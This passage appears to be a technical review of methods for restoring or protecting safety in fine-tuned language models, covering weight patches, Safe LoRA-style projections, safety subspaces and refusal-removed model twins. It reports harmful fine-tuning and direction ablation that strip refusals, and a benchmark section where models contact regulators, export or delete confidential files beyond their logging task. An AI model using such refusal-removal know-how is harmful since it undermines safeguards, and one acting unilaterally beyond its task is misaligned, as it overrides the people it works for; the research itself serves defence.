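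Every Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3.5 9B model trained only on harmful data gave 100% safe answers after the TRACE patch. With RESTA, the three Llama models gave 99%, 15% and 8% safe answers, and the Qwen models gave at most 10%. When the training data mixed harmful examples with a useful task, models repaired with TRACE gave at least 94% safe answers, and their task scores stayed within 1.7 points of the unrepaired models' scores. Li and colleagues did not include LSSF in the comparison.

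They also trained patches in other ways. The general-knowledge score (MMLU) is for the original model with each patch added.

| How the patch was trained | Safe answers (%) | MMLU (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No patch | 9.6 | 68.3 |
| On the undamaged model only | 16.0 | 65.9 |
| On the final damaged model only | 9.0 | 66.4 |
| Throughout the simulated run | 100.0 | 68.0 |
| Throughout the run, without task data for the patch | 5.1 | 24.7 |

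The range of damaged states evidently matters a lot. Li and colleagues suggest that a patch trained on one state overfits to it. In the last row, the patch broke the model so that it repeated the same tokens, and the classifier rated few of its answers as safe. General damage is therefore unlikely to explain the 100%.

TRACE in effect does the safety training in advance and stores it as a patch that is added to the weights. The patch learned to answer every harmful request with the same refusal sentence, so it is hard to rule out that it makes the model refuse indiscriminately. Task scores and MMLU show that the model still answers plainly harmless requests, but Li and colleagues did not test harmless requests that look harmful. They also say that the patch doesn't fully restore the original boundary between harmful and harmless requests.

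### The cost of auxiliary models

The main argument for the extra training is that its results can be reused across customers' models. TRACE took 1,245 seconds to prepare and 0.41 seconds to apply to each customer's model, compared with 140 and 6.7 seconds for RESTA. By these figures, TRACE takes less total time once there are 176 customers. Either method's running time is trivial for a large provider, so the choice should depend on how well the methods work. For someone repairing only one model, the time spent training auxiliary models is hard to justify if a short round of safety training would do.

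A weight difference can be reused only in models that share a starting point. Swapping two neurons in an MLP block, along with their incoming and outgoing weights, moves the numbers to different places without changing the model's behaviour. Two models trained separately from scratch may therefore compute similar things at different positions, and a difference taken from one would be close to noise in the other, even if their matrices have the same shapes. Bhardwaj and colleagues left transfer between different language models to future work.

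A weight difference learned on one model can still work when added to a model from the same family that has had much more training. Lowet and Kurzeja trained their adapters on base models and added them unchanged to the instruction-tuned versions. Training directly on the instruction-tuned models was not consistently better. Reusing arbitrary fine-tunes helps less. Ilharco and colleagues searched 427 compatible models on Hugging Face for task vectors that would improve four fine-tuned language classifiers, and the best choices raised average accuracy only from 78.1% to 78.6%.

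RESTA, LSSF and TRACE also require somebody to create an unsafe model and then secure or delete it. The weight difference is sensitive too, because anyone who has both a repaired checkpoint and the exact vector added to it can subtract the vector and recover the unrepaired model. TRACE avoids this problem by assuming that customers use the model only through the provider's servers and never receive the weights or the patch. A developer who publishes weights would have to keep the vector private.

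## Testing whether a reference pair isolates safety

Safe LoRA treats the weight difference between a base model and its chat version as a record of safety training. But chat training also teaches a model to follow instructions, keep to a conversation format and write in a certain style. If these changes share directions in weight space with the safety changes, an edit guided by the difference will affect all of them.

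### What the main directions of chat training do

*Safety Subspaces are Not Distinct* (Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues, 2025) tested this assumption on the base and chat versions of five models with 1 to 7 billion parameters. For each matrix, they applied SVD to the difference between the base and chat weights. The left singular vectors u₁, u₂ and so on are directions in the matrix's output, ordered by how much chat training changed the matrix along them. The first k span the top-k subspace, and the matrix P = u₁u₁ᵀ + … + uₖuₖᵀ projects onto it.

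They then fine-tuned the chat model again to produce three kinds of weight update. The useful update came from 20,000 mathematics problems, the harmful one from 4,000 unsafe answers, and the mixed one from data that was 80% mathematics and 20% unsafe. They split each update ΔW into PΔW, the part inside the subspace, and the rest. They measured usefulness by accuracy on GSM8K, and harm by having GPT-4o mini rate the model's answers to harmful requests from 1 (least harmful) to 5.

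Ponkshe and colleagues used two random controls. One was k singular vectors picked at random from the same weight difference, and the other was the top k singular vectors of a random matrix. A subspace with a quarter of the directions held about a quarter of the squared size of any update, whichever way they chose it. So harmful updates were not unusually concentrated inside or outside the top directions, though one might expect them to be if those directions were specific to safety.

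The choice of subspace did affect behaviour. The table shows the results of keeping only half of an update's directions. Each cell gives GSM8K accuracy in per cent after the useful update, then the harm score after the harmful one.

| Model | Chat model | Whole update | Top half | Random half, same difference | Random half, random matrix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 47 / 1.55 | 61 / 2.09 | 55 / 1.92 | 53 / 1.78 | 53 / 1.74 |
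| Qwen2.5 3B | 61 / 1.47 | 72 / 2.16 | 65 / 1.81 | 64 / 1.62 | 64 / 1.66 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 74 / 1.30 | 81 / 2.12 | 76 / 1.66 | 74 / 1.53 | 75 / 1.48 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 13 / 2.80 | 36 / 4.07 | 25 / 3.51 | 23 / 3.37 | 22 / 3.34 |
| Llama 2 7B | 20 / 1.74 | 30 / 3.41 | 26 / 2.61 | 25 / 2.09 | 25 / 2.15 |

On every model, the top half kept more of both the accuracy gain and the rise in harm than either random half did. On average it kept 47% of the accuracy gain and 54% of the rise in harm, compared with 33% and 32% for a random half of the same directions. So the directions that chat training changed most have large effects on the model's behaviour, and further training can use them to make the model more accurate or more harmful.

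The paper slightly overstates its results when it says that these directions amplify helpful and harmful behaviour "equally". The top half of the directions had a larger advantage over the random half in harm than in usefulness. On Llama 2, the top half kept 52% of the rise in harm and the random half kept 21%, but their accuracy differed by only one point. Accuracy gaps of one or two points are about as large as the sampling error on GSM8K's 1,319 test problems. The clearest accuracy gap is on Llama 3.2 with a quarter of the directions, where accuracy was 21% for the top directions and 16% to 17% for the random ones.

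Keeping 99% of the directions should preserve almost all of the rise in harm, but on Qwen2.5 7B it preserved only two thirds. Rounding may be the cause, because the models store their weights at low precision and a projected update contains many tiny numbers. The shortfall was similar for all three subspaces, so the comparison between them still holds.

### Removing directions from a mixed update

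A defender would like to delete the harmful part of a mixed update and keep the mathematical ability. Ponkshe and colleagues tried this by removing the top-k subspace from it. As they removed more directions, accuracy and harm fell at similar rates, and both fell faster than when they removed random directions.

The paper charts these results without listing the numbers, but it does give figures for keeping the top half of the mixed update and discarding the rest. On Qwen2.5 3B, accuracy dropped from 73% to 65% and the harm score from 1.99 to 1.69, which undid 67% of the gain in accuracy and 58% of the rise in harm. On Llama 2, it undid 50% of the gain in accuracy and 69% of the rise in harm. Neither pattern looks like a clean separation of the two effects.

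Damage to the models doesn't explain the results, because on the two smaller Qwen models, MMLU scores stayed within about a point under every projection and refusals of harmless prompts never exceeded about 6%. Projecting one layer at a time didn't separate the two behaviours either.

They also compared the main output directions of the updates. If the k₁ columns of Q₁ and the k₂ columns of Q₂ are the main directions of two updates, the overlap is ‖Q₁ᵀQ₂‖² / min(k₁, k₂). It is 0 for perpendicular subspaces and 1 if one contains the other. The useful and harmful updates overlapped with each other more than either did with chat training. If a shared safety subspace existed, chat training and harmful training should overlap most, since they push safety in opposite directions. However, the useful and harmful updates both started from the same chat model and used the same training settings, which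 could make them similar whatever the data.

A base and chat pair is a crude test of whether safety has its own directions, because most of chat training has nothing to do with safety. Ponkshe and colleagues therefore trained safety-tuned versions of two base models as well. The projections again failed to separate safety from usefulness. This time the strongest overlap was between the useful update and the safety training, while the harmful update overlapped with the safety training much less. These pairs are cleaner but still a weak test, because they contained little safety or usefulness to separate. Safety tuning lowered Llama 2's harm score only from 4.27 to 3.54, and the safety-tuned model solved just 2.4% of the mathematics problems. Ponkshe and colleagues report that their conclusions also held for a version of Llama 3.2 1B trained for safety with DPO.

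### How projection methods can still succeed

Several papers report that projections built from similar subspaces protect safety with little loss of performance. One explanation is that P captures only an update's output directions, not its sign or the inputs that trigger it. Suppose u pushes the model towards refusing, k₁ detects harmful requests and k₂ detects mathematics problems. Safety training adds uk₁ᵀ, harmful training adds −uk₁ᵀ and mathematics training adds uk₂ᵀ. The outputs of all three updates lie in the span of u, so no projection of the output can separate them. A method that used the inputs could easily keep the mathematics update and drop the harmful one.

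*AsFT* (2025) reports that harmful updates are nearly perpendicular to the difference between aligned and unaligned weights, with a cosine of about 10⁻⁴, compared with 10⁻³ for random directions. It concludes that harm lies mainly outside the alignment direction. Such a small cosine is compatible with the overlap that Ponkshe and colleagues found, although the two results seem to contradict each other. In the example above, ukᵀ₁ and ukᵀ₂ have a cosine of zero if k₁ and k₂ are perpendicular, even though they write along the same direction. The small cosine is also weak evidence that harmful updates are special, because almost any two unrelated updates are nearly perpendicular in a space with so many dimensions.

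*A Guardrail for Safety Preservation* (2025) describes a projector that, while the user's model trains, blocks changes that would shift the model's activations on harmful prompts. Without the projector, the harmful score rose from 3.6% to 52.0%, while task accuracy was almost the same (28.0% with it and 28.6% without). The projector is built from a few hundred prompts, not from a reference pair, so this result doesn't show whether the difference between two models isolates safety.

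Safe LoRA is harder to reconcile with these results because it projects onto output directions taken from a base and chat pair. It keeps the part of an update that lies inside those directions, which turned out to be more harmful than a random part of the same size. Yet in *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) found that a close relative of Safe LoRA's projection does more than shrink the update. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 100 harmful examples, then either projected every adapted matrix or shrank each update to the length it would have had after projection. The original model refused 92% to 96% of harmful requests.

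| Treatment of the update | Length left (%) | Refusals, adapters on all matrices (%) | Refusals, adapters on attention only (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Projection | 8–17 | 88–96 | 80–94 |
| Scaling to the same length | 8–17 | 48–78 | 28–70 |
| Random subspace | 42–46 | 2–36 | 2–22 |

(The random subspace left much more of the update in place, so it isn't a fair comparison. The ranges cover three training runs, and those for length also include other fine-tunes.)

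The two papers compare the part of the update inside the chat-training directions with different baselines, which could explain why they seem to disagree about whether that part is especially harmful. Suppose a random subspace covers a quarter of the output dimensions. Projecting an update onto it keeps a quarter of the update's squared size, and so half its length, but on average only a quarter of its effect along any given output direction. Scaling the same update to half its length keeps half of the effect. If the projection onto the chat-training directions keeps 35% of the harmful effect, it looks harmful compared with the random projection but safe compared with the scaled update. An update's effect on refusals isn't linear, but the example shows that the two papers' results need not contradict each other.

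The control from Lee and colleagues also doesn't show that the projection spares useful learning, since these fine-tunes contained no useful task. A projection that leaves a tenth of an update's length may remove nearly everything the model learned. When Ponkshe and colleagues kept only the top 1% of directions, which also leaves about a tenth of the length, Llama 3.2's harm score was 2.89, close to the chat model's 2.80. Its mathematics accuracy also fell back to 14%, close to the chat model's 13%. Projection can therefore seem to spare useful learning when the task needs only a small part of the adapter, as summarisation may, but fail to do so on mathematics.

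Another success comes from a different kind of pair. Perin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *LoX*, trained Llama-2-7B with DPO on human preferences about helpfulness and harmlessness, and subtracted the base model's weights. Only six directions per matrix were enough to reproduce the trained model's safety to within one percentage point. They then edited the trained model by adding 1.25 times the part of the weight difference along those six directions. This makes the model's safety more resistant to later fine-tuning:

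| Later fine-tuning | Harmful answers, unedited (%) | Harmful answers, edited (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Dolly (general instructions) | 52 | 7 |
| Alpaca (general instructions) | 32 | 9 |
| GSM8K (mathematics) | 11 | 0 |
| Purely harmful examples | 63 | 9 |

After training on GSM8K, accuracy on it was 36.5% with the edit and 37.1% without. This fits the finding that the strongest directions have large effects whatever they are used for. Perin and colleagues don't need directions that affect only safety, because they amplify a change that already has the right sign and responds to the right inputs. Filtering is harder because it requires choosing which parts of someone else's update to discard.

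How far safety can be separated may also depend on how the model learned it. *Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace* (2025) compares the directions of a safety update with the main directions of the model's own weights. The similarity was typically below 0.1 when the safety training used LoRA and generally above 0.4 when it updated all the weights. An editor who controls the safety training could therefore use LoRA to make safety easier to separate. For already-trained models, *Rethinking LLM Fine-Tuning via Weight Space Reparameterization* (2026) describes an existing approach that finds one subspace for safety and another for utility, then removes from the safety subspace whatever they share. This helps only if what remains still controls safety.

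Ponkshe and colleagues say that their results are compatible with the success of activation steering. Steering shows that some direction strongly affects refusal in one model on one kind of prompt, but not that the direction affects only safety or keeps its role after fine-tuning.

### Prompt formats in comparisons of activations

One can also compare the two models of a pair by running the same prompts through both and subtracting their activations instead of their weights. *Measuring Alignment-Induced Activation Shifts Correctly* (Nakamura, 2026) points out that this difference mixes the effect of chat training with the effect of prompt formatting when each model receives prompts in its usual format. A chat model normally receives prompts inside a chat template, which marks the start and end of each turn, while a base model normally receives plain text.

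Giving both models the template removes the difference in input, but chat training also changes how the model processes every prompt, harmful or not. Nakamura therefore subtracts the average change on harmless prompts as well. Economists call this a difference-in-differences, and use it to separate the effect of a policy from changes that would have happened anyway.

Suppose the residual stream has two dimensions, one for conversational style and one for refusal, with the following average activations.

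| Prompts | Base model, plain text | Base model, template | Chat model, template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | (0, 1) | (4, 1) | (10, 4) |
| Harmless | (0, 0) | (4, 0) | (10, 1) |

- The usual comparison on harmful prompts gives (10, 4) − (0, 1) = (10, 3), which is mostly style. Its cosine with the refusal axis is 0.29.
- With the template on both models, the difference is (10, 4) − (4, 1) = (6, 3), with a cosine of 0.45.
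- The same calculation on harmless prompts gives (10, 1) − (4, 0) = (6, 1). Subtracting this leaves (0, 2), which lies exactly on the refusal axis.

Nakamura applied these comparisons to three pairs, with 200 harmful and 200 harmless prompts. To measure how concentrated the change is, Nakamura stacked the activation differences for the harmful prompts into a matrix and counted the singular directions needed to cover 95% of its squared size. The paper calls this count the effective rank. It also reports the cosine between the strongest direction and a known refusal direction, which is the chat model's average activation on harmful prompts minus its average on harmless ones. The table gives averages over layers.

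| Measure | Comparison | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 2 9B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effective rank | Usual | 46 | 34 | 34 |
| | Template on both | 12 | 17 | 16 |
| | Full correction | 41 | 43 | 59 |
| Cosine with refusal direction | Usual | 0.32 | 0.37 | 0.18 |
| | Template on both | 0.34 | 0.39 | 0.18 |
| | Full correction | 0.77 | 0.86 | 0.50 |

Using the template on both models removed a 2.0- to 3.9-fold inflation of the measured rank but hardly changed the direction. The full correction raised the cosine from 0.18–0.39 to 0.50–0.86. Treating the strongest direction of the usual comparison as the safety direction would have been mostly wrong on all three models.

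The low ranks of 12 to 17 mainly reflect a general effect of chat training, not a compact safety mechanism. With the template on both models, one large shift common to all prompts accounts for most of the squared size, so few other directions are needed to reach 95%. When Nakamura completed the correction by subtracting the average shift first, the rank rose again, to between 76 and 80. Differences between English and French text, or between questions and statements, also have a low rank, about two to three times the value for safety.

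Part of the increase in cosine follows from how the corrected difference is defined. Rearranging the terms shows that the average corrected difference equals the refusal direction minus the base model's difference between harmful and harmless prompts. In the example this is (0, 3) − (0, 1) = (0, 2). If the base model didn't distinguish the two kinds of prompt, the average would equal the refusal direction, whatever chat training had done. So the cosine is a useful check that the correction removed style and formatting, but it isn't independent evidence that the result is about safety.

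The correction also leaves in any other difference between the two sets of prompts. The harmful prompts are requests for help, while the harmless ones are factual questions. If chat training changed how the model handles requests for help, that change would remain after the subtraction. Harmless requests for help would make a better control.

To test causation, Nakamura took the three strongest directions measured with the template on both models and removed them from the middle layers while the chat models ran. Refusals fell from 99% to zero on Gemma, from 96% to 54% on Qwen and from 97% to 80% on Llama. Removing three random directions left refusals at 94% or more on all three models. The measured directions therefore matter for refusal, though the strongest were not always the most important. On Llama, removing the second-strongest direction by itself had no effect.

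The confound arises only when someone runs the models, so it doesn't affect the weight difference in Safe LoRA. But that difference still contains whatever the chat model learned about the template, and no choice of prompts can remove it. The contrastive fine-tunes in the previous section address this by training both copies with the same format.

### Copies with their refusals removed

Other studies compare a chat model with a copy whose weights were edited to remove refusals, and attribute any difference in behaviour to safety training. Such a copy can still follow instructions and use the chat template, which avoids the main problems with a base model.

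*ToolAlignBench* (Keluskar, Bhattacharjee and Liu, 2026) used four such pairs to study whistleblowing. Each model had to summarise and log a company's confidential documents, and had tools for sending email and for exporting, changing or deleting files. In 64 of the 128 scenarios, the documents revealed serious wrongdoing. Each model ran every scenario five times. One column of the table shows how often the models contacted outsiders, such as regulators or journalists, in the wrongdoing scenarios. The other two columns cover all scenarios.

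| Model | Contacted outsiders (%) | Contacted people inside the company (%) | Completed the logging task (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 43.4 → 6.9 | 51.7 → 23.4 | 98.9 → 93.0 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 27.5 → 0.3 | 35.3 → 10.3 | 89.4 → 95.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 17.5 → 18.4 | 29.5 → 43.1 | 83.9 → 85.0 |
| Qwen2.5 Coder 32B | 7.2 → 5.0 | 44.1 → 35.5 | 97.3 → 74.8 |

Whistleblowing on Gemma fell from 139 of 320 runs to 22, a drop far too large to be chance. One possible explanation is that refusal and whistleblowing share a mechanism, so removing one weakens the other. But a shared mechanism should show up in the other models too, and whistleblowing on Llama rose by only three runs, which is best read as no change.

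A side effect of the edit could also explain much of the pattern. In all four models, contact inside the company moved in the same direction as contact with outsiders, so the edited Gemma may simply send fewer emails of any kind. The edited Qwen completed the logging task in 74.8% of runs, compared with 97.3% for the original, which points to general damage. The total rate of misbehaviour in the wrongdoing scenarios, which includes exporting and deleting files, fell on Gemma and Mistral but rose from 61.6% to 86.3% on Llama and from 52.5% to 64.1% on Qwen. Keluskar and colleagues take these mixed results as a sign that different parts of training shape different behaviours, but the results could equally mean that the edited copies differ from the originals in several ways.

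The contrast between Mistral and Llama can't be put down to the model families alone, because their altered copies weren't made purely by editing weights. Both copies belong to the Dolphin series of "uncensored" models, and OpenRouter, a service that hosts models, describes the Mistral one as a fine-tuned variant of the original. Its developers therefore trained it on their own data, which could have taught it to leave outsiders alone. Only the Gemma and Qwen pairs have a copy described as simply edited. The rate fell a lot in one pair and slightly, from an already low level, in the other. Two pairs are too few to distinguish a shared mechanism from a side effect or a difference between families.

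An edit of the same size along a random direction would show how much of Gemma's fall is a side effect. Testing several models from each family would show whether the family matters.

### Checking an edited twin against matched training

Researchers can also check an edited twin against models trained for the purpose. Yoon, Park and Ritter (2026) did this in *Who Pays More for Safety?*, which studied whether safety training makes models less helpful in some languages than in others. They had a language model judge answers to harmless prompts that look harmful, and measured the loss of helpfulness by how often the judge preferred the edited twin's answer to the original's.

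The check on this measure used two versions of Qwen3-8B-Base, both trained on the same 60,000 instructions in several languages. One was then trained on 20,000 more ordinary instructions, and the other on 20,000 English safety examples. The table compares the downside of safety measured with this pair to the downside measured with an edited twin of the released Qwen3-32B.

| Language | Matched training (%) | Edited twin (%) |
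|---|---|---|
| English | 57.9 | 57.4 |
| Chinese | 41.5 | 55.6 |
| Vietnamese | 43.8 | 47.0 |
| Arabic | 41.4 | 44.1 |
| Thai | 39.5 | 45.0 |

In this model family, the penalty was largest in English under both methods, which is reassuring because only one of them involves an edit. (In Gemma 3 and Qwen2.5, it was larger outside English.) But their results differ for Chinese, where the gap from English is 16.4 points with matched training and 1.8 with the edited twin. Yoon and colleagues suggest that the released model had much more safety training in Chinese than theirs did. That is plausible but hard to check, because the company's training data are private and the two models also differ in size.

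Even the matched pair differs in more than safety. The ordinary instructions were spread over six languages, while the safety examples were all in English, so the safety-trained version also had more training in English and less in the others. This imbalance should make safety training appear to reduce performance less in English. It appeared to reduce performance more in English, so the imbalance probably doesn't explain the result.

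Yoon and colleagues also checked whether the edit had harmed performance in some languages more than others, which would distort the comparison. On ordinary multilingual tests, the change in score in other languages differed from the change in English by 0.6 to 1.9 points on average, depending on the model. This check takes little effort, and a similar one would suit ToolAlignBench, where the edited Qwen had trouble with the basic task.

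### What each kind of pair controls for

They also considered other comparison models. A base model often can't hold a coherent conversation, so its answers are a poor baseline. A model trained only to be helpful would be better, but companies rarely release one, and it may still have had some safety training. The table covers these and the other pairs that weight-editing methods use.

| Pair | Held constant | Left to vary besides safety |
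|---|---|---|
| Base model and its chat version | Architecture and pretraining | Instruction-following, chat format, style and anything else learned in chat training |
| Base model and a version trained on safety preferences | Architecture, pretraining and everything before the preference training | Answer format, length, and whatever else the preferred answers have in common |
| Chat model and a copy trained to be harmful | All of the original chat training | Topics and style of the harmful examples, and general damage from the extra training |
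| Two copies trained towards opposite behaviours | Starting weights, questions and format | Any difference between the two sets of answers, such as length or tone |
| Chat model and its edited twin | Training data and most of what the weights encode | Side effects of the edit; safety training that doesn't work through refusal remains in both |
| Chat model and an "uncensored" fine-tune | Starting weights, if the fine-tune began from the chat model | All the data used in the extra training |
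| Two models trained alike except for one part of the data | Starting weights, training settings and the rest of the data | Language, topic and style of the part that differs |

Training two models alike gives the most control, but the result describes those two models, not a model that a company released. For a released model, an editor usually has to choose between a base model that differs in too many ways and a damaged or edited copy made afterwards. Zhou and colleagues chose a damaged copy because breaking a model's safety takes far less data than building it. The difference they get therefore shows how safety breaks, which may not be the reverse of how training built it.
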